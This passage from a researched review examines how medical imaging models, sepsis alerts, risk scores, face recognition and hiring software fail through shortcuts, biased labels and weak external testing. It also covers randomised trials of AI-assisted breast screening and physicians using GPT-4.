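| Ink, cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink marks on the skin more than tripled the model's false alarms but lowered its AUC by less than 0.05, so someone who read only the AUC would have thought the problem minor. The ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas. Melanomas still mostly scored higher than harmless moles, which kept the AUC high, but many harmless moles crossed the threshold for "melanoma".

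Each mole was photographed with and without ink, so the ink must have caused the extra false alarms. Why the network responded to ink is less certain. The researchers suggest that too many of the melanomas in its training images had markings. If so, held-out images from the same clinics would have had the same link between ink and melanoma, and the ink would have helped the network on its ordinary test. The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret. These images produced fewer false alarms than the photographs without ink, so cropping must have removed other misleading features as well.

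### Drains in collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. An X-ray taken afterward can show both the collapsed lung and the drain, and the drain is much easier to see.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network, trained on the NIH images, that was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. A radiologist then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The usual test had not revealed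 this difference because 80% of the collapsed lungs in it already had drains.

Doctors most need to find the patients without drains, since an untreated pneumothorax (collapsed lung) can kill. Testing at a new hospital might not reveal the model's reliance on drains either, because doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues warned that, in their own field, a model that relies on common medical practice might generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

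Hidden stratification occurs when a single label covers groups of patients whom a model handles very differently. It can happen even when the model doesn't rely on a false cue. A network that detects hip fractures, with an AUC of 0.994, found 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Experts can look for such groups by listing them in advance and labeling the test cases accordingly, but they may leave out an important one. They can also look through the errors, as the radiologist did, though this takes time and depends on the person noticing a pattern. A computer can do part of the search by grouping cases that the network represents similarly and comparing the groups' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the group with the most errors had drains, compared with 84% in the group with the fewest. This method helped little with X-rays of bones and joints.

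*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason automatic grouping can fail. The grouping uses the network's internal features, but training encourages a network to discard differences between scanners, even if those differences affect its accuracy. Sorting patients by age or sex won't find such failures either, because hospital records often omit these scanner differences.

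*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer models that answer questions about images, which can have good overall accuracy but fail badly on particular diagnoses. The NIH labels come from written reports, and some images labelled as showing a collapsed lung were taken after treatment, so the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

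### Gaps between groups of patients

A shortcut can also produce unequal results for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that chest drains were not equally common in the two sexes and that networks recognised collapsed lungs significantly better in one sex. When the researchers balanced the data by drains, the difference was no longer significant. Adding more X-rays of one sex to fix the gap might therefore have left its main cause in place.

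Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined group differences on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the target diagnosis and the training method. They then froze each network's features and trained a new last layer to predict race, age or sex from them. The features contained substantial information about all three, as did the features of networks trained on skin and eye images.

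A network may contain demographic information, such as a patient's age, without using it for a diagnosis. But networks with more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they wrongly cleared sick patients. For age, this correlation was 0.82 in networks that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points.

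Several training methods, including the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, closed gaps in error rates between patient groups on new X-rays from Boston with little loss of AUC. One such gap was a 20-point difference between two age groups in how often networks missed an enlarged heart. However, among networks that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration across the two groups.

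The corrections did not reliably work at other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere too, but this was not true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic studied, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the link was weak.

The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) describes a network trained on X-rays from Stanford. On Stanford X-rays, the rates at which it wrongly cleared sick men and sick women differed by 0.1 percentage points. On Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Networks whose features contained less information about race, age and sex were often the fairest at new hospitals. This finding may help developers choose between models, but a hospital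 can't use it to determine whether a particular model will be fair to its own patients.

More recent systems have also performed worse for some patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested a large chest X-ray model on five public datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these gaps were consistently larger than those of radiologists. The comparison with radiologists makes it less likely that the gaps arose only because some groups' X-rays were harder to read.

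A fair comparison must also account for differences in illness between the groups. If older patients have more of the diagnoses that a model finds difficult, it will do worse on them even if it doesn't use age. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* controls for this by giving every group the same mix of diagnoses and of positive and negative cases. If a language model reads written cases, a tester can control for illness even more closely by changing only the patient's described background.

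*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes pathology networks that can infer race or sex from tissue slides, and links this to lower accuracy in classifying lung cancers of African American patients. It also cites a training method, FAIR-Path, that at best reduced differences between groups by 88.5%. PathoROB showed that a network can also recognise the medical centre from a slide, so differences between groups may partly come from differences between the centres that treated them.

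*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes a counterexample, a model that reads pathology reports and predicts where in the body a cancer began. Few of the features it used also helped to predict race, and removing those few changed its scores for White, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 percentage points. Scores for smaller groups varied more, but those groups had too few patients to determine why.

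### Leakage and the shortage of outside tests

An outside test also protects against leakage, in which information about the test cases influences the model before the test. This can happen, for example, when the same patient's X-rays appear in both the training and test sets. Zech's and DeGrave's teams avoided this by putting all of each patient's X-rays in the same set.

Leakage is harder to notice when it happens before the data is split into training and test sets. Suppose a developer has 1,000 yes-or-no blood markers for each of 20 patients, and none of the markers is related to the disease. By luck, the best marker will probably match the diagnosis in about 17 of the 20 patients. If she selects that marker and then splits the patients, it will be about 85% accurate on both sets, but it will be right only half the time on new patients. If she had split the patients first and selected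 a marker using only the training set, its accuracy on the test set would have averaged 50%. Testing the marker at another hospital would reveal the mistake, because those patients weren't used to select it.

Many researchers still do not run an external validation, which tests a model on data from a source not used to develop it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies of foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The reviewers could confirm an independent external validation in 173 of the studies (24.5%). Only 10 (1.4%) reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty, so a doctor would usually have no published basis for trusting such a model's confidence scores. The review covers research papers up to August 2026, many of them about methods of adaptation,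 and its figures don't show how thoroughly companies test the products they sell.

Studies that do include outside tests often report worse performance. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at new sites, although most still caught more than 85% of the sick patients. Lower specificity means more false alarms, as with the inked moles. Training on data from several centres improved results at other sites. The pneumonia study is consistent with this: the network trained on two hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, even though its score on the pooled test was misleading.

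Tools for finding bias have themselves had less testing in medicine. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) noted in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* that developers had mostly applied them in other fields.

### One outside test or repeated local ones

A single outside test shows how a model performed at one hospital during one period. Other hospitals may use different scanners, treat a different mix of patients or label disease differently. Zech and colleagues note that a model can do better in an outside test than in an internal one, for instance if the outside images are unusually clear examples. They recommend testing at a varied collection of hospitals under real working conditions, and the radiology review calls for local testing before clinical use. The evidence on fairness also supports local testing, because a model that treats groups equally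 at two hospitals may not do so at a third. The tests also need repeating, since a hospital can replace a scanner or open a new ward.

The objection to testing a model at each hospital is that many hospitals lack the staff and have too few cases. Indiana's 3,807 X-rays included 39 with pneumonia. A model that catches 38 of those 39 has a measured sensitivity of 97%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to almost 100%. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many cases, or about 15,000 X-rays, and someone would have to check the diagnosis for each. If a tenth of the patients belong to a minority group, the original 39 cases would include about four of them, too few for a useful estimate of the model's sensitivity in that group.

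A hospital could test a model on 150 X-rays with confirmed pneumonia and 150 without, taken from its records, instead of checking 15,000, because AUC, sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common a disease is. It would have to draw both groups from the same scanners and departments. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake in the COVID-19 data, and a model could score well by recognising where an X-ray came from. The hospital would also need a separate estimate of how common pneumonia is among its patients to check calibration.

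Which patients a hospital tests a model on matters as much as how many. A hospital that tested the pneumothorax model on all its recorded cases would include many patients who already had chest drains, and could get a misleadingly good result. It should test the model on untreated patients, because its doctors would use the model to diagnose them.

Small hospitals could also combine their cases, but they would then need to calculate the AUC within each hospital and average the results. A single AUC for the whole pool would partly measure how well the model tells the hospitals apart.

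## What happened when biased systems were put to use

Hospitals often begin using a prediction model without first testing it on their own patients. Any fault in its data then affects real decisions, and someone has to work backwards from the results to find it. Researchers traced faults this way in a sepsis alert and in a score used to allocate extra care. People harmed by face recognition and hiring software have had to do much of this work themselves, usually by going to court.

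### The sepsis alert

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs. A third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it, and its early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a model that regularly gives every hospital patient a sepsis risk score. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

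*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843, about one in eight, developed sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Doctors had already given most of the 843 antibiotics promptly. Only 183 had not received them promptly, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

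In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the tool's lower accuracy on the labels used to develop it. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. The network that recognised collapsed lungs by their chest drains similarly relied on signs of treatment.

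A second University of Michigan study measured how much this mattered, using scores the model had given to 77,000 patients. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which are the ones that matter for an early warning, it was 53%, close to guessing.

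Epic disputed the 2021 result. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's argument that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had not tuned the model first. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that Epic also complained that the researchers defined sepsis differently and ignored two published studies of the product. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company claimed that its model flagged 27% fewer patients than an older checklist for sepsis.

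The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC takes every threshold into account, and a higher threshold would have missed even more patients. Tuning wouldn't have raised the AUC much either. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as having fixed weights, so a hospital could change when the alert went off but not how the model ranked its patients.

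Epic had a better point about definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version in a Massachusetts hospital group, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Across the same 198,494 visits, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Differences in definition may explain some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. But the second Michigan study found its steep drop by changing only which predictions it counted.

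### The second version

Epic released the new version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic started work on it in February 2021. That was four months before the critical study appeared, so the study can't have prompted the project. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can train it on their own records.

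Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version of the model, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. The table gives results for the new version. The third column counts only predictions made before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected). The last two columns give the alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases and the share of patients flagged at that threshold who had sepsis.

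| Health system | AUC | AUC before doctors acted | Threshold score | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The AUC hardly fell when the researchers removed the doctors' actions, which is good evidence that the new version depends on them much less. The Massachusetts results were more mixed. Removing predictions made after a blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference under the same definition of sepsis, but removing those made after a lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

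The scores are easy to misread. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A cutoff score of 14 in Michigan catches the same share of cases as a cutoff of 37 at Emory, so a nurse who moves between hospitals would have to learn the scale again.

The labels are still flawed because the consensus definition, as researchers apply it to hospital records, counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, she counts as healthy, and any alert about her counts as false. An alert can also lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version went live, which suggests that this second effect was small.

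By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems use a commercial risk score to identify patients with complicated illnesses for extra help, such as more contact with nurses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score from one widely used product. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick White patients.

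Suppose a programme enrols everyone whose predicted costs are at least $10,000 a year. Each chronic illness costs $2,500 a year among patients with good access to care and $2,000 among those with poor access. Patients in the first group qualify with four illnesses, but those in the second need five. The model can predict everyone's costs exactly and still treat the second group unfairly. A held-out test won't reveal the unfairness, because its labels are also costs. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in separate health records.

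The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is an estimate of what would happen if equally sick patients were treated equally, not a result from a repaired product. To reduce the disparity, the researchers used the same kinds of data but trained the model to predict a different label, a combination of health and cost. HealthExec reports that this reduced the bias by 84%, measured as the extra illness among Black patients compared with others given the same score.

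New York regulators told Optum, the company behind the score, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The researchers worked unpaid with the developer to repair the score. Government Technology quotes them as stressing that the product "is not unique", because predicting cost was a common approach across the industry.

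### Face recognition in the laboratory

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned faces made up about 80% of one standard public collection and 86% of another, so an average score on either could hide such errors. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the audit could not show what caused the errors.

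The companies released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates above 20% for that group.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported on demographic differences in 189 algorithms that identify people from their faces rather than guess their sex. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another in some groups than in others, and these false matches were especially common for African and East Asian faces. Several algorithms developed in China did not have the higher rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. Some of the most accurate algorithms had only small differences between groups. NIST has since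 published error rates by sex, age and region of birth for newer algorithms, so a police force can check the one it uses.

Even a low error rate can produce many false matches in a large search. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 30 million faces will return about 30 innocent people. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, every result is wrong. The people returned will look like the culprit because the search selects for resemblance, so an officer who compares the two faces and sees a resemblance has learned very little. Useful confirmation has to come from evidence other than the face, such as a bank record or a phone's location.

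### Arrests after a false match

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dismissed the charges. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her complaint alleges that a Fargo detective sought the warrant based on a facial recognition match from Clearview AI, without other evidence that she had ever been to North Dakota.

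Police in neighbouring West Fargo reviewed the same match and did not seek charges because nothing else supported it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report on the lawsuit. If this account is right, both forces received the same false match but only Fargo's had the woman arrested, so the case separates the system's error from the decision to act on it unusually well. In March 2026, Fargo's police and city government acknowledged errors in the investigation.

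Other complaints describe officers who had access to contrary evidence. Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had approached a child. A search of a police database listed him as a possible match to grainy footage. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, his complaint says the officer treated this as a near-certain identification and ignored that the suspect was known as a regular customer.

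In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned, reportedly with "100 percent certainty". Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. A police officer arrested him anyway, and suspected he had an accomplice at the licensing department. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there was none.

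Courts have started to treat police failure to corroborate a face recognition match as a separate legal issue. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly arrested him for cheque fraud based only on a match. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not ruled on whether the detective is liable.

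Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, said in September 2026 that there were at least 16 known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States. Most of the people publicly known to have been misidentified are Black. Higher false-match rates for Black people could help explain this, but so could the make-up of police photograph databases and the way officers treat Black suspects, and 16 cases are too few to separate these causes.

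### Hiring software

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool shows how past decisions can become training labels. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that the company had trained models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Amazon's staff had noticed the bias by 2015. They made the models neutral to those terms but couldn't be sure that other terms weren't having the same effect, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources, five unnamed people familiar with the project, said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

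Much less is known about the software in *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched US case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruiting platform, and says he was rejected every time. He began to suspect that a machine was screening him out when one rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, he recalls in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The hour suggests that the rejection was automated, but a fixed rule about minimum qualifications could have triggered it without any machine learning.

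Mobley sued in 2023, and other applicants have joined him. They allege that Workday's tools disadvantage people by race, age and disability, partly through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. On 22 June 2026 the judge let most of their claims proceed, including those under California's employment law and the federal disability law. She dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet found that the software discriminates, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* points out that the June decision is not a ruling on the merits.

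Workday calls the claims false. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, it says that employers keep control of hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". But the care-management score disadvantaged Black patients without using race, so leaving out protected traits does not rule out bias. Workday also says it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Results for each group, with enough detail for outsiders to check, would be better evidence than either side has made public so far.

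### The people these systems replace

A biased model may still be fairer or more accurate than the people who would otherwise decide, since people can be biased too. Amazon's tool learned from human hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

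*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with New York judges. The judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, and under the law there, they must consider the risk that the defendant won't return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from past cases. In their simulation, following the model could cut missed court appearances by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42% without more missed appearances. The model could achieve either result while reducing racial disparities in who was jailed.

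Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might release a young man because his family came to court to support him, but the file doesn't record that they were there. A model trained only on released defendants may then rate young men with his record as safe and recommend releasing others who have no such support.

The researchers' solution was to compare lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned largely by chance. Imagine that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The model picks the ten defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judge released them, so the researchers can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released. This avoids guessing what jailed defendants would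 have done if released, but it can only test the model's advice to jail more people than a lenient judge would. The researchers had to make further assumptions to estimate what would happen if the model released people whom nearly every judge jails.

The result still seriously challenges the view that such decisions should simply be left to people. Courts might not see the same gains, because the simulation used historical cases and judges might overrule the model. A missed appearance is also a cleaner label than rearrest, which many other risk scores predict and which depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop.

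### Failures nobody noticed

These cases can't show how often biased systems cause harm, because there is no national count of arrests that followed a face match. The sixteen wrongful arrests could be out of a few thousand such arrests or out of a million. The true number of wrongful arrests may also be much higher than sixteen. The Reno lawsuit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests by one police force, though no court has established that. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says that some officers deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. When that happens, a defendant may never learn that a search led to the arrest.

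The known cases are also unrepresentative, because people found them where they could check whether the system was right. Michigan's hospital had records of both the sepsis scores and what happened to the patients. Obermeyer's team could compare risk scores with blood tests and diagnoses. Osorio could show that he had been elsewhere. A rejected job applicant usually has only an email, and cannot see who got the job or how the software ranked her. So the shortage of proven hiring cases is weak evidence that hiring tools work well. But researchers and journalists look for failures and publish the striking ones, so a list of scandals is also a poor guide to the average system.

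Estimating the error rate would require records of ordinary cases as well as disasters. A police force could log every face search, including those that produced no leads, and have someone outside the investigation check a random sample against other evidence. An employer could interview a random sample of the applicants its software had rejected, without telling the interviewers which ones they were.

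## Trials in which people worked with and without AI

A randomised trial can show whether a system helps even if nobody knows which cues it uses. Researchers randomly assign cases to be handled with or without AI, so the two groups are alike on average, and a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from breast screening in Sweden. Trials of physicians using language models have had more mixed results.

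### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a commercial program, Transpara, could replace some of those readings without missing more cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. Only 172 women opted out, so the participants closely matched the people who normally attend screening.

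Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to finish their own reading before turning on the program's marks around suspicious areas. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
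|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

The AI group had cancer detected at a 29% higher rate (95% CI 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The software failed to score 368 examinations, but the researchers still counted those women in the AI group, so the results reflect these failures.

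The radiologists often overruled the program. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls. The trial therefore supports a particular way of combining the program with experienced radiologists. MASAI did not test letting Transpara clear low-risk examinations with no human reader.

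### Cancers that appeared between screenings

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, since the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

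Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures need some care because the AI group had 65 more known cancers, while two random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number. The interval cancer rates above correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of 420 and 355.

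Luck may explain part of this difference. AI probably found some of the additional cancers one screening earlier than they would otherwise have been found. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity equally, so sensitivity can't be used to tell them apart.

The types of cancer found provide some evidence of both benefit and overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the other group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the other. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*,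 interprets the additional cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is more cautious, noting that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths. Later screening rounds could help settle this, because if AI is finding cancers earlier, there should be fewer left to find in the AI group next time.

### Using a model without knowing its cues

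The researchers could test Transpara without knowing how it recognised cancer. If a false cue had made it miss many cancers in these clinics, those cancers would have shown up later and been counted as errors. The researchers also used biopsies and a cancer registry to establish who had cancer, so agreeing with a radiologist did not by itself count as being correct. This avoids the fault in the first Epic sepsis model, which learned to predict when doctors would act.

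However, the trial would not have revealed a shortcut that worked on all its mammograms. They all came from one manufacturer's machines, and the program might rely on something peculiar to those machines. There is slight evidence that its scores depend on the setting. The company had calibrated Transpara to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% received one in the trial. The women may have been at lower risk than those used for calibration, but whatever the reason, fewer examinations than expected got a second reader.

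Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about small groups. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the target population had an immigrant background. If a group made up a tenth of the women and had average results, radiologists would find about 34 cancers in that group with AI and 26 without. The confidence interval would run from about a fifth fewer cancers with AI to more than twice as many. The results for invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, are also uncertain. Radiologists found 31 such cancers with AI and 40 without, a difference that could reflect chance or a real weakness.

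MASAI tested version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the newer version was no better at flagging cancers that screening had missed. Such a comparison can quickly reveal whether a new version is worse, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. A new trial could show this, but it could take years. MASAI's final result appeared almost five years after the first woman joined.

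Colonoscopy trials also found benefits. In two trials that Sánchez describes, software that highlighted possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Neither trial measured cancers prevented. A non-randomised study found that doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. Other changes over the same period could explain that fall. If it reflects lost skill, a trial that compares doctors with and without AI over a few months could easily miss it.

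### Physicians with GPT-4

The trials of language models discussed here graded written answers to case descriptions, so their results are further from patients' outcomes than MASAI's. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Some could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the others had only those sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

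Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the reason physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Some may have ignored good advice, and others may have asked poor questions and received poor answers. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference between the groups was −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit from GPT-4 is possible.

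Goh's team then tested decisions about how to manage a patient's care in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In the trial, 92 physicians answered questions about five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% CI 2.7 to 10.2) than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that the physicians with GPT-4 still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

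Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve collaboration between clinicians and AI by instructing GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its answer with the clinician's and criticise both. Of 70 clinicians, the 27 who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and the 43 who gave their own answer first scored 82%. Clinicians without AI averaged 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%.

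The 2025 preprint *From Tool to Teammate* explains that the 75% was the average for the first answers of clinicians who saw the AI's opinion second, rather than the result of a separate randomised group. Their improvement to 82% might therefore be partly due to looking at the case again. The trial randomised whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion first or second, and the 3-point difference between the two orders was small enough to be due to chance.

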